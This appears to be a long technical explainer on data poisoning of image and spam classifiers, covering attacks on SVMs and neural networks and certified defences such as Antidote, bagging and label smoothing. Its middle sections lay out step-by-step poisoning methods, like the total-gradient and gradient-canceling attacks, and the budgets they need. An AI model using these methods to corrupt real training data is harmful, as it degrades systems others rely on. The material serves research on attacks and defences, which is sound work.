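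Clean accuracy is a poor guide to vulnerability. Removing the borderline emails lowered Enron's clean error to 0.2%, better than that of the 1s and 7s, and left it just as vulnerable. Adult has by far the highest clean error but lost little to poisoning. The two ratios do better, as the three most resistant datasets have the highest values of both. (Suya and colleagues computed them on correctly classified test examples, which matters mainly for Adult, where the SVM gets a fifth of the cases wrong even without an attack.)

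The digits look resistant only when the increase in error is measured in percentage points. Their error rose by just 2.4 points, from 1.2% to 3.6%, but that is triple the original rate. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may matter more in security-critical uses, but they rank the datasets by the absolute increase.

### Why separation and a small feasible set help

The 2023 paper proves its exact results for a much simpler problem. Each example is a single number, the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and the SVM's weight can only be +1 or −1. Training determines where the cutoff lies and which side of it belongs to which class. The attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u.

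In this setting an optimal attack needs to place points only at the two extremes, labeled "positive" at −u and "negative" at u. If those points have a high enough loss, the SVM's best fit reverses direction and misclassifies nearly everything it used to get right. Otherwise the attack can only shift the cutoff.

Suppose the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker has a budget of 3%. With the class centres at −1 and 1, the average clean hinge loss is 0.40 in the correct direction and 2.01 in the reversed one. A poisoned point at the extreme has a loss of about 1 + u in the correct direction and none in the reversed one. Reversal therefore requires

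0.03 × (1 + u) ≥ 2.01 − 0.40,

which holds once u is about 53. With the centres at −3 and 3, the two clean losses are 0.01 and 4.00, and u has to be about 132. Well-separated classes make the wrong direction more costly for the SVM, so the attacker has to reach further out. If the valid inputs end at 100, the attack reverses the classifier on the closer pair of classes and fails on the other.

A real SVM can also shrink its weights, so the damage can be gradual. When Suya and colleagues allowed this in simulations, the error rose steadily with u, and faster when the classes were less distinct. Shrinking the weights reduces the very large loss from a distant poisoned point, but it also moves the clean examples' scores closer to zero, where a slight shift of the cutoff misclassifies many of them.

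For real data, the paper has an upper limit in place of an exact answer. For an SVM it is

worst-case error ≤ clean hinge loss + ε × (1 + size).

This is the minimax bound evaluated at the clean classifier, with the size of the feasible set used as a proxy for the worst feasible loss. Well-separated classes with low spread keep the clean loss small, and a small feasible set limits how much loss each poisoned point can add.

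The limit is loose, though. Suya and colleagues searched for the classifier that gave the lowest minimax bound and got an approximate limit of 20.1% for the undefended digits at 3% poison, and 34.9% for Dogfish. The best known attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%, so an undiscovered attack on the undefended digits could still be several times more harmful.

Real scores also follow bell curves only roughly. If the Enron scores followed them, a separation of 1.18 standard deviations would imply a clean error of about 28%, ten times the actual figure. The theory plausibly explains the ranking of the datasets, but it cannot predict how much error an attack will cause.

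### Making the digits vulnerable

The datasets in the table differ in many ways, so their ranking shows only a correlation. Suya and colleagues also altered the digit task while keeping the budget at 3%.

One experiment kept the clean digits the same and changed only the rule for valid images, so that the attacker could use pixel values up to a limit c, far above the value for full ink. Images with such values could not exist in practice.

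| Highest pixel value allowed | Increase in error | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the real limit) | 2.4 points | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.6 points | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4.9 points | 0.08 |
| 5 | 7.8 points | 0.05 |
| 10 | 15.6 points | 0.02 |

Every row used the same clean data and therefore had the same clean error of 1.2%, so the whole change came from the attacker's wider choice of poison.

In another experiment, Suya and colleagues kept the pixel limits but changed the mix of digits. In both the training and test data, they replaced the digits furthest from the boundary with up to ten copies of the 3% of correctly classified digits closest to it. With ten copies, the clean error was still 1.1%, but the attack raised it by 8.1 points. Separation divided by spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55. The feasible set also became larger relative to the separation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect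 of the spread. It still produced two versions of the digit task with nearly the same clean error and very different vulnerability.

The pixel experiment also bears on a rival account, the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which concerns targeted attacks. Under the conjecture, a defender with N training examples can tolerate a number of poisoned points proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to classify a given test case correctly. Brighter poison does not change n, which depends only on clean data, but it increased the damage more than sixfold. Suya and colleagues conclude that the conjecture can fail to capture the effect of the feasible set, and that it may be too pessimistic when attackers can only add points and want to raise the overall error.

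### How many points does a bad classifier cost?

All these experiments fix the budget and measure the error. The 2020 attack by Suya and colleagues, which pulls the SVM towards a chosen bad classifier, can measure the budget instead. The attacker sets how close the SVM must get to that target and counts the points needed to get it there. Suya and colleagues proved that, for convex losses with a suitable penalty on large weights, the attack brings the SVM arbitrarily close to any target that some training set could produce.

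They also proved a lower bound on the number of points. Let θₚ be the target and θ any other classifier. The SVM will learn θₚ only if no alternative has a lower total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. On the clean data alone, θ usually has the advantage, and each poisoned point can reduce that advantage only by the amount its loss is lower under θₚ. Leaving out the terms for the penalty on large weights, this gives

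number of points ≥ [L(θₚ; D_c) − L(θ; D_c)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θₚ; x, y)].

For example, if the target has a total clean loss of 5,000 and the alternative has 1,000, the attacker has to make up a difference of 4,000. If no valid image's loss is more than 2 lower under the target than under the alternative, that takes at least 2,000 images. Any alternative θ gives a valid bound, so the algorithm computes one for each classifier it passes through and keeps the highest.

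The bound depends on the same features of the data as the 2023 theory. When the classes are well separated, a bad classifier has a much higher clean loss than a good one, which makes the numerator large. A small feasible set limits the denominator.

| Dataset | Intended error | Points used | Share of clean data | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s | 5% | 1,737 | 13.4% | 874 |
| 1s and 7s | 10% | 5,458 | 42.0% | 3,850 |
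| 1s and 7s | 15% | 6,192 | 47.6% | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 10% | 32 | 1.8% | 15 |
| Dogfish | 20% | 89 | 4.9% | 45 |
| Dogfish | 30% | 169 | 9.4% | 83 |

These are attacks on an SVM without a filter. Adding copies of real digits with flipped labels was much less efficient and took 6,510 points to reach 5% error.

The lower bound of 3,850 points applies only to the classifier that the attack produced, and another classifier with the same error may need fewer. In the comparison with the 2012 attack, 1,951 points were enough for an error of 11.4% with a better target classifier.

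An attacker needs fewer poisoned points to reach a target classifier with a low loss on the clean data, because moving to it raises the SVM's loss on that data less. The original targets came from the decoy method of Koh and colleagues, which selects examples for label flipping by their loss under the clean classifier. Suya and colleagues updated the classifier during the selection. For a target with about 11% error, this lowered the total clean loss from 4,941 to 3,233 and the number of poisoned points from 5,810 to 2,432.

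Even with the better target, the digits required a budget of 15% for an error of about 11%, while Dogfish needed less than 2% for 10%. (The 2023 comparison reports a weaker result for Dogfish, 8.7% error with 3% poison, perhaps because it put different limits on the feature values.)

### A lenient test for defences

Linear classifiers do not generally resist poisoning as well as they do on the 1s and 7s, even within MNIST. Replacing the 1s and 7s with 4s and 9s nearly triples the damage from the same budget. Koh and colleagues also ran the min-max attack on a linear SVM for all ten digits, where 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the sphere filter.

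The features used to represent the examples also matter. In 2023, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using features from several neural networks. As the networks improved with depth and training, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the damage was −0.98. Better features may therefore give a defender some protection, provided nobody has poisoned the network that produces them.

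At a realistic budget, attacks on the 1-versus-7 task do too little damage to test a defence well. At 3% poison, the strongest known attack on an SVM with no filter adds 2.4 percentage points to the test error, or about 52 more mistakes on 2,163 test images. A filter that removed nothing would score almost as well as a perfect one. Suya and colleagues saw no point in protecting the dataset at 3%, so they raised the budget to 10% to measure the effect of filters on the digits.

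The Enron emails are harder to defend than the digits. Without a filter, the attacks in the 2023 paper raised the error on Enron to 34.8%. With the sphere and slab filters together, the error still reached 28.8%, so filters that keep the digits safe at this budget prevented only a small part of the damage to the emails. A defence that fails on 1s and 7s, as the filter with estimated centres did at 30% poison, has failed on data that are relatively easy to defend.

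## Attacking neural networks on handwritten digits

The attacks on 1s and 7s described so far all target linear classifiers, so neither the certified limit of 7% nor the 40% error from 2017 applies to a neural network. Steinhardt and colleagues attacked linear SVMs in their 2017 paper. Drews and colleagues correctly say this when they describe their datasets, but in their overview they cite the same paper as an example of researchers using the 1-versus-7 task to study the poisoning of deep neural networks.

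A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them, such as replacing negative sums with zero. These functions allow curved or bent boundaries between classes, which can separate classes that no flat boundary could. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at every position in the image, which helps it detect a stroke wherever it occurs.

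None of the network experiments described below uses the 1-versus-7 pair alone. One uses 1s, 5s and 6s, and the rest use all ten digits. When Lu and colleagues surveyed earlier indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers in 2022, every attack they listed for the 1-versus-7 pair targeted an SVM or logistic regression. (Logistic regression is another linear classifier, which replaces the hinge loss with the smooth function log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ,x⟩)). This function approaches zero for well-classified points but never reaches it.) Even without poison, a linear classifier's error rate is about ten times as high on all ten digits as on 1s and 7s, so the figures for the two tasks are not directly comparable.

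### Why the method for SVMs breaks down

The 2012 attack on SVMs worked out how the trained weights would respond to a small movement of the poisoned image, without retraining. The same idea works for any model with a smooth loss. Let J be the training loss, L the validation loss, θ the trained weights and x the poisoned image. At the end of training, the slope of J with respect to θ is zero, and it must still be zero after x has moved slightly and the model has retrained. This condition gives

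slope of L with respect to x = −(∂²J/∂x∂θ) · (∂²J/∂θ²)⁻¹ · (∂L/∂θ).

The right factor measures how the validation loss depends on the weights, and the left factor measures how changing the image changes its contribution to the training gradient. The middle factor, which measures how far the weights shift in response to that contribution, is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights.

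*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, by Muñoz-González and colleagues, attacks a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights. The network's Hessian has about 200 billion entries, which would fill some 800 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. The conjugate gradient method avoids storing or inverting the Hessian, but the formula still assumes that training has brought the slope of J very close to zero. Reaching that point takes a lot of computation, and developers often stop training well before it.

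A network's training loss is also non-convex, with many separate local minima. The formula describes how one minimum shifts as the poisoned image changes. A defender who retrains from new random weights may end up at a different minimum, where the poison could have little effect.

### Tracing training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiate the training procedure itself, so they do not need to assume that training has finished. They train the model for a fixed number of steps, T, and calculate how the weights at that point depend on the poisoned image. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the slope of J from the weights, so the image affects the weights at every step.

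In a model with a single weight w that starts at 0, a clean point pulls w towards 1 and a poisoned point pulls it towards x, so the training loss is J = ½(w − 1)² + ½(w − x)². With a step size of 0.25, each gradient descent step replaces w with 0.5w + 0.25(1 + x). After two steps, w = 0.375(1 + x), so raising x by 0.1 raises w by 0.0375.

The attack gets the same 0.375 by working backwards from the last step, which contributes 0.25. Each step keeps only half of the old weight, so the first step's influence has halved by the end and it contributes 0.125. Complete training would give 0.5, and five steps already give 0.484. A short, unfinished training run can therefore be enough for the attacker to work out which way to move the image.

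The backward pass needs the weights at every step, but storing them all for a large network would take too much memory, so the algorithm reconstructs them as it goes by adding back the gradients that training subtracted. This requires a training method that changes the weights smoothly and that the attacker can reverse, such as gradient descent with a fixed step size.

In the digit experiments, the attacker optimised one image at a time, starting from real digits with false labels.

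| Classifier | Digits | Training images | Poisoned images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All ten | 1,000 | Up to 60 | Test error almost doubled |
| Logistic regression | All ten, to make 8s read as 3s | 1,000 | Up to 40 | Error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50% |
| Logistic regression | 1, 5 and 6 | 1,000 | 10 | Error rose from 2% to 4.3% |
| Convolutional network | 1, 5 and 6 | 1,000 | 10 | No significant rise |

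The attack was much more effective than random label flips against logistic regression on all ten digits. It did no significant damage to the convolutional network, but that test was only a proof of concept, with less than 1% poison and five random splits of the data. The same budget more than doubled the linear classifier's error, so the network did show some resistance. The poisoned images computed for the network also looked identical to the digits they started from, so the search may have stalled close to its starting point.

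The same paper reports results for a much smaller network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, trained on 100 examples. When the attacker controlled 15% of the data in a spam-filtering task, this network's error rose to 25%, compared with 30% for two linear classifiers. In a malware task, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. A nonlinear decision boundary therefore does not by itself protect a network from this attack.

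To speed up the attack, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, trained a second network to produce the poisoned images. This was up to 239 times faster than estimating the effect of each pixel separately, but did slightly less damage. Their attacker feeds the poison to a network that has already learned from clean data and keeps updating, whereas in another threat model the defender trains a new network on a mix of clean and poisoned data.

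### The total-gradient attack

The 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues also uses a second network, the generator, but it measures success on a classifier trained from scratch. They used the full MNIST dataset, with 42,000 images for training and 18,000 for validation, so a 3% budget allowed 1,260 poisoned images. The attack has these steps:

1. Train a classifier on the clean digits, and train the generator to reproduce the digits it receives.
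2. Give the generator 1,260 training images with their labels, and add the images it produces to the training set with the same labels.
3. Change the generator's weights slightly, in the direction that raises the classifier's validation loss.
4. Train the classifier for 20 more steps on the clean and poisoned images together.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after 200 passes.
6. Discard the classifier, train a new one on the clean data plus the final poison, and test it.

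Step 3 uses the *total* gradient, which accounts for how the new images will change the classifier. The formula is the same one with the Hessian, but evaluated at the classifier's current weights instead of at the end of training. Conjugate gradient makes the calculation feasible. A larger budget does not slow the attack, because the attacker adjusts the generator rather than individual images.

The table gives the rise in test error, in percentage points, with 3% poison. The plain network has three layers, and the convolutional network has two convolutional layers followed by an ordinary one.

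| Classifier | Clean error | Label flips | Back-gradient | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.65% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27 hours) | 2.79 (1.1 hours) |
| Plain network | 1.96% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) |
| Convolutional network | 0.87% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network ran for 90 days and caused nine additional mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The total-gradient attack caused 111 in about three days. The min-max attack, which raises the loss on the clean and poisoned data combined, made the network slightly more accurate.

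The attack had to anticipate the retraining to do much damage. When Lu and colleagues left out step 4, so that the classifier never responded to the poison during the attack, the damage to the plain network fell from 1.50 points to 0.02. Without the generator's early training, the damage to the convolutional network fell from 1.11 points to 0.41.

The poisoned images for the two networks look like ordinary digits and carry their original labels. A filter that removed the 3% of training images with the highest loss made almost no difference. *Sever*, a defence that removes examples with unusual gradients, slightly reduced the damage, to 0.98 points for the convolutional network.

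Lu and colleagues also tested poison made for one classifier on the others. Images made for logistic regression lowered the two networks' accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. Images made for the convolutional network lowered the plain network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison made for it. They lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 from poison made for it. The search against logistic regression therefore did not find a better attack that was possible with the same budget, although logistic regression is the easiest of the three classifiers to analyse.

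### Choosing the bad network first

An attacker who could edit a network's weights directly would have a much easier task. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared the total-gradient attack with parameter corruption, an existing method of doing this. The convolutional network lost 1.11 points when the total-gradient attack changed its weights by 74% of their original size. Parameter corruption changed the weights by only 50%, but the network lost 24.78 points. Much more damaging weights therefore lay closer to the clean ones than those the poison produced. Lu and colleagues asked whether existing poisoning attacks were too weak to reach such weights or whether some barrier kept poisoned data from producing them.

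Their *gradient canceling* attack starts from bad weights θ chosen by parameter corruption. It then looks for poisoned images that would leave training no reason to move away from θ:

g_clean(θ) + ε · g_poison(θ) = 0,

where g_clean and g_poison are the average slopes of the loss on the clean and the poisoned images. This is the idea behind the KKT attack on SVMs, extended to other losses and to networks. The attacker starts from real digits, keeps their labels, and changes their pixels by gradient descent until the sum is as small as possible. Since θ stays fixed throughout, the attacker doesn't have to retrain anything along the way.

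Logistic regression with a fixed penalty has a convex loss, so if the total gradient is zero at some classifier, training will find it. With a neural network, training could stop at a classifier where the gradient is zero, but if it starts from random weights it may stop at a different one. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained every classifier from scratch before measuring the damage.

| Classifier | Total gradient, 3% | Gradient canceling, 3% | With valid pixels, 3% | With valid pixels and Sever, 3% | With valid pixels, 10% |
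|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 22.97 | 11.28 | 9.66 | 26.77 |
| Plain network | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 | 2.26 | 5.10 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 | 12.50 |

The figures are again rises in test error, in percentage points. The higher results at 3% poison depend on images that a simple check would reject, because their pixel values fall outside the range of the clean data. The results with valid pixels are therefore the fairer measure. In those, 3% poison raised the convolutional network's error from 0.87% to 6.74%, or from 87 mistakes to 674.

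### A barrier, and what it rules out

There is a barrier as well. For logistic regression with two classes, Lu and colleagues proved that poison can produce the weights θ only if

ε ≥ ⟨θ, g_clean(θ)⟩ / 0.28.

The numerator measures how strongly the clean data pull the weights inwards, towards zero. This pull is usually strong for bad weights that make confident mistakes, because their loss is high and shrinking them would reduce it. The poison has to pull outwards just as hard. A poisoned point with a score of t on the side of its own label pulls outwards with a strength of t/(1 + eᵗ). This strength peaks at about 0.28 when t = 1.28 and falls to 0.03 at t = 5, where the classifier already fits the point so well that larger weights would barely reduce its loss. If the inward pull of the clean data is 0.1, the attacker needs a budget of at least 36%, however extreme the poisoned points are.

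Lu and colleagues confirmed the threshold on artificial data and also ran the attack on a logistic regression classifier trained on 1s and 7s. The poison generally came closer to producing the target weights as the budget approached and passed the threshold.

For networks, a similar condition on the last layer is necessary but may not be sufficient. The two-class formula puts the threshold for the convolutional network's target at 98%, or nearly one poisoned image for every clean one. (The version proved for ten classes gives a threshold about four times lower, but Lu and colleagues found the two-class formula more informative in practice.) Yet 3% poison caused a loss of 9.55 points, 39% of what the target weights would have caused. The threshold applies to reaching one particular set of weights exactly, so an attacker who only wants a worse network can stop before reaching those weights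 or pick another target.

Better targets make the attacks more damaging than the original ones did. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, because every score keeps its sign, but it weakens the inward pull of the clean data. With halved target weights, 3% poison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 44.11 points instead of 22.97, and that of the convolutional network by 12.03 instead of 9.55. These attacks did not have to respect the pixel limits.

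### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has surpassed these attacks on harder images. On all ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a 3% budget, the total-gradient attack lowered the accuracy of a standard 18-layer network by 5.54 points, and gradient canceling lowered it by 13.73. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) differentiates through the training run, as the back-gradient attack did, but for a modern network. By corrupting 1,000 of 40,000 training images, or 2.5%, the attack reduced test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, which is below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the clean data.

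Gradient canceling reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in the same test, compared with 13.73 points in its own paper. The two experiments used different networks and training schedules, and perhaps differed in how strictly they limited the pixels. Evidently, an attack's effect can depend heavily on the training procedure.

The metagradient attack similarly depends on a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and its inventors modified their procedure to respond this way. Against an unmodified procedure, the attack still reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

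*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) attacks networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. If training pushes such a neuron's sum below zero for every image, its output is always zero, its weights receive no further corrections, and it stays "dead". Adding 200 specially constructed samples left a network's accuracy on the MNIST digits 10% below that of clean training after five passes through the data, even though the learner shuffled the training set. In the full MNIST training set, 200 images would be 0.3% of the data.

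That deficit may not be permanent. Lu and colleagues trained their classifiers for 100 passes in 2022, and a network that is behind after five may still catch up. Two versions of the 2026 attack lost most of their effect at the third pass and finished close to clean accuracy. Changing only the order of the training examples also reduced accuracy in the same paper, but the network kept learning in those runs too. The result is a warning about short training runs, and longer runs are needed to rank it against the earlier attacks.

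### Are networks resistant, or are the attacks weak?

Several results suggest that networks resist indiscriminate poisoning. In both comparisons by Lu and colleagues, the same budget lowered accuracy by fewer percentage points for the networks than for logistic regression. Even when mislabelled images were as numerous as clean ones, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points for the plain network and 0.07 for the convolutional one. A plausible reason is that a network is flexible enough to fit odd examples without changing its predictions elsewhere, while a linear classifier has only one flat boundary per pair of classes, and every badly fitted point affects that boundary.

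But relative to each classifier's original error, the attacks damaged the convolutional network more than logistic regression. The total-gradient attack multiplied the error of logistic regression by 1.4 and that of the convolutional network by 2.3. Gradient canceling with valid pixels multiplied them by 2.5 and 7.7, respectively. A user who chose the convolutional network for its accuracy would lose most of that advantage.

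The history of the attacks is a stronger reason to doubt the networks' apparent resistance. With 3% poison, the back-gradient attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. The 2022 attack lowered it by 1.11 points, and the 2023 attack, with valid pixels, by 5.87, 65 times the back-gradient figure. The dataset, budget and clean accuracy were the same each time, so most of the apparent resistance came from the weakness of the attacks. The convolutional network looked more robust than the plain one under the 2022 attack but lost more accuracy under the 2023 attack.

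The 5.87 points also exceed the limit of about three points for a defender who directly minimises the number of mistakes. Networks, like SVMs, minimise a substitute loss instead, so that limit does not apply to them.

Neural networks are probably harder to poison than linear classifiers in one respect, because the attacker needs far more computation and has less control over where training ends. Better algorithms have repeatedly reduced this difficulty, so the small losses reported for networks are lower limits on the possible damage and poor evidence that a network is safe.

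These results may still overstate what an outsider could do. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient canceling, like most such attacks, assumes a fixed network design and access to the clean training data. They also acknowledge that a defence which adapts to the attack might stop it.

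## Proofs that a prediction cannot be changed

The certified limit of 7% for the filtered SVM applies to the average over all test images, but for some decisions the average matters little. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of loans and parole, where each applicant needs to know that nobody could have tampered with the data to force the outcome of their case.

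A *pointwise* guarantee means that a single prediction would be the same for every training set the attacker's budget allows, as in the decision-tree setting of Drews and colleagues. The prediction can still be wrong, but it would then have been wrong without the attack too, as Rosenfeld (2020) explains in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*.

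A prediction that cannot be changed may still be wrong, so researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose predicted labels provably cannot change within the attacker's budget. Suppose a classifier labels 97 of 100 images correctly, and a proof covers 80 of its predictions, of which 78 are correct. Its certified accuracy is 78%, and no attack within the budget can push its accuracy on these images below that, even if the attacker could prepare a separate poisoned training set for each image. Certified accuracy therefore limits the damage from indiscriminate attacks as well as targeted ones.

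A classifier that ignores its training data is perfectly robust to poisoning. One that always predicts "1" has a certified accuracy of 52.5% on the 1-versus-7 test set against any attacker budget. Results for this task are useful only to the extent that they exceed that figure.

### Training a tree on many datasets at once

Drews and colleagues use a tool called Antidote to avoid retraining on every possible training set. As before, up to n points in the observed training set T may be malicious.

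A decision-tree learner splits the training points into two groups using the yes-or-no question that makes the groups most uniform. It measures uniformity by Gini impurity, which for two classes in proportions p and 1 − p is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 for a group with a single class and 0.5 for an evenly mixed group. For each question, the learner multiplies each group's size by its impurity and adds the two results, then picks the question with the lowest total. It splits each group again in the same way, up to a maximum depth. To classify a new image, the tree applies its questions until the image reaches a final group, then assigns that group's most common label.

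All of this depends only on counts, and removing up to n points lowers any count by at most n. Antidote can therefore describe all the possible training sets by a pair ⟨T, n⟩, which is a list of points and the number that may be missing from it. To check the prediction on x, it works as follows:

1. Start with the full training set and the budget, ⟨T, n⟩.
2. For each possible question, calculate a range that contains every score it could have after the removals.
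3. Keep every question that might have the lowest score.
4. For each of these questions, keep only the points that give the same answer as x. Up to n of them may still be missing.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the tree reaches its maximum depth.
6. Calculate a range for each label's share of the final group. If the lowest possible share of one label is higher than the highest possible share of every other label, the prediction is robust.

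The prediction on x depends only on the path that x takes through the tree, so Antidote ignores every other branch and never builds the whole tree.

### Thirteen points

Drews and colleagues illustrate the idea with 13 points on a line, each white or black. The points at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. The tree is limited to a single test of the form "is x at most c?", and the task is to classify the number 5 when an attacker may have planted up to two of the points.

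The best question on the full set is "is x at most 10?". It puts seven white and two black points on the left, where the impurity is 2 × 7/9 × 2/9 = 0.35, and four black points on the right, where it is 0. Its score is 9 × 0.35 + 4 × 0 = 3.1. Moving the cutoff to 11 would put a third black point on the left and raise the score to 4.2. The paper gives 3.2 for this cutoff, which does not match its own formula. The number 5 goes left, where 7/9 (0.78) of the points are white.

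The cutoff at 10 remains the best whichever two points are missing. The white share of the left group falls to 5/7, or 0.71, if both are white points from that group, and rises to 1 if they are its two black points. The share therefore always lies in the interval [0.71, 1], so the tree always classifies 5 as white. Proving this does not require training the 92 possible trees.

The number of white points lies between 5 and 7, and the size of the group between 7 and 9. Dividing the first range by the second gives [5/9, 1], which is wider than necessary. The lower end combines the smallest white count with the largest group, which cannot occur together because removing two white points also shrinks the group. Antidote's implementation calculates the shares exactly and gets [5/7, 1].

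It doesn't do the same for the scores, and the lost precision can make a proof fail. When two points may be missing, the paper's formulas put the score for a cutoff at 10 between 0 and 5.1. For a cutoff at 4, they guarantee only a score of at least 1.3. The ranges overlap, so step 3 has to keep the cutoff at 4 as a possible winner, although none of the 92 trees would use it. With that cutoff, the number 5 goes right, into a group of four white and four black points where either colour could win. The automatic calculation therefore fails to prove a prediction that all 92 trees agree on.

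In program verification terms, Antidote is *sound* but *incomplete*. Every prediction it proves robust is robust, but it fails to prove this for some robust predictions. A proof may fail because an attack exists, because the ranges were too wide, or because the computer ran out of memory or time.

### Ones and sevens

Drews and colleagues ran Antidote on 100 randomly chosen test images, with trees trained on all 13,007 digits. For one image of a 7, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that the tree would still have classified the image as a 7 if up to 192 of the training images had been malicious, which covers about 10⁴³² possible training sets.

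With trees of depth 2, which apply at most two tests to any image, Antidote proved 38 of the 100 predictions robust against 64 malicious points, in about 800 seconds each. These trees are 97.6% accurate on clean data, so nearly all 38 predictions are probably correct. For the other 62, Antidote did not establish whether 64 malicious points could change the label.

The result is still notable because decision trees have a reputation for instability. Changing a few training points can alter the question at the top of a tree and everything below it. Antidote's proofs allow the questions to change as long as the final label stays the same.

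Deeper trees are more accurate but much harder to analyse, because the possibilities multiply when the learner could choose any of several questions that score almost equally well. Suppose nine points remain, at most one is missing, and the learner might cut at either 3 or 4. The point 4 then ends up in a group with either 0, 1, 2 and 3 or 7, 8, 9 and 10. Antidote can merge the two groups into one description, but this description has to allow for five missing points out of nine instead of one. It can also keep the groups separate, which is more precise but uses more memory and time.

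The researchers compared the two options on black-and-white digits, where each pixel is simply on or off, with trees of depth 3 and 64 malicious points:

| How Antidote treats the alternatives | Predictions proved, out of 100 | Average time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges them | 15 | 0.7 seconds | 150 MB |
| Keeps them separate | 52 | 32 seconds | 1,650 MB |

At depth 4, keeping the alternatives separate took 933 seconds on average. Ordinary grey images are even harder, because the learner can split each pixel's brightness at many different values, and removing a training image can create new ones. At depth 3 on these images, every attempt that kept the alternatives separate exceeded the one-hour limit, even with a budget of 0.05%.

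### A vote among models

Antidote analyses an ordinary learning algorithm without modifying it. Robustness is easier to prove for a learner designed to be provably robust, such as one that takes a vote among many models.

Suppose a developer divides the training images into nine separate groups and trains one model on each. On one test image, seven models vote "7" and two vote "1". Each image an attacker inserts falls into a single group, so it can change at most one vote.

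| Inserted images | Worst possible vote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 |

Inserting any two images cannot change the label. This holds regardless of what the images look like or how the models learn, because the argument assumes that one poisoned image gives the attacker complete control of a model.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, apply similar reasoning to bagging, a much older technique in which each model trains on a random sample of the data. The samples may overlap, so a poisoned image can affect several votes, but small samples will usually miss it. If an attacker has modified r of n training images and each model sees k random draws, the chance that a sample contains no modified image is

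(1 − r/n)ᵏ.

For the 1-versus-7 task, Jia and colleagues used k = 50. If an attacker modifies 50 of the 13,007 images, about 82.5% of samples contain none of them, so the attacker can influence at most 17.5% of the votes. Each vote that switches sides narrows the winner's lead by two votes, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 35 percentage points.

The necessary lead depends on what the attacker may do. For the same 50 images, the paper's formulas require a lead of about 35 points if the attacker can modify images, 21 if the attacker can only insert them, and 18 if the attacker can only delete them. Modification is the most powerful because modifying an image amounts to deleting it and inserting another.

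In practice the developer estimates the vote shares by training a finite number of models, 1,000 in these experiments. Some certificates could therefore be wrong, but the probability that all the certificates for the test set are correct is at least 99.9%.

The certified accuracy was 96.95%, so about 2,097 of the 2,163 test images keep their correct label after an attacker modifies, deletes or inserts any 50 training images. On all ten digits, with 60,000 training images, the method reached 91.1% against 100 poisoned images.

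Bagging's weakness is that each model trains on little data. Increasing k, the number of images drawn for each model, makes the models more accurate but also more likely to train on a poisoned image. With k = 50, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee a label against more than about 179 modified images, or 1.4% of the training set. Work on attacks commonly uses a 3% budget, and certifying any prediction at that budget would require a k of at most 22. Jia and colleagues proved that no analysis can remove this limit without assumptions about how the individual models learn.

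### Smoothing over the labels

An attacker who can only flip labels is much weaker, so a defence against that attacker alone can tolerate far more flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues use *randomized smoothing*, a method originally developed to protect trained models against altered inputs, but they add the noise to the training labels instead. Conceptually, the method trains a classifier on every possible pattern of label flips and records each classifier's prediction on the test image. The final prediction is the majority vote, with each pattern weighted by how likely it is if each label is flipped at random with probability q.

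An attacker's flips barely change the mix of noisy label sets, because random flips have already blurred the original labels. If a share p of the vote goes to the winning label, that label cannot change after r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))].

This formula gives the following numbers of certified flips:

| Share of votes against the winner | Certified flips at q = 0.3 | Certified flips at q = 0.45 |
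|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 80 |
| 1 in a million | 18 | 309 |
| 1 in a trillion | 38 | 653 |

More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same vote. It also makes the noisy classifiers worse, so their votes become less unanimous, and the developer has to choose a noise level that balances the two effects.

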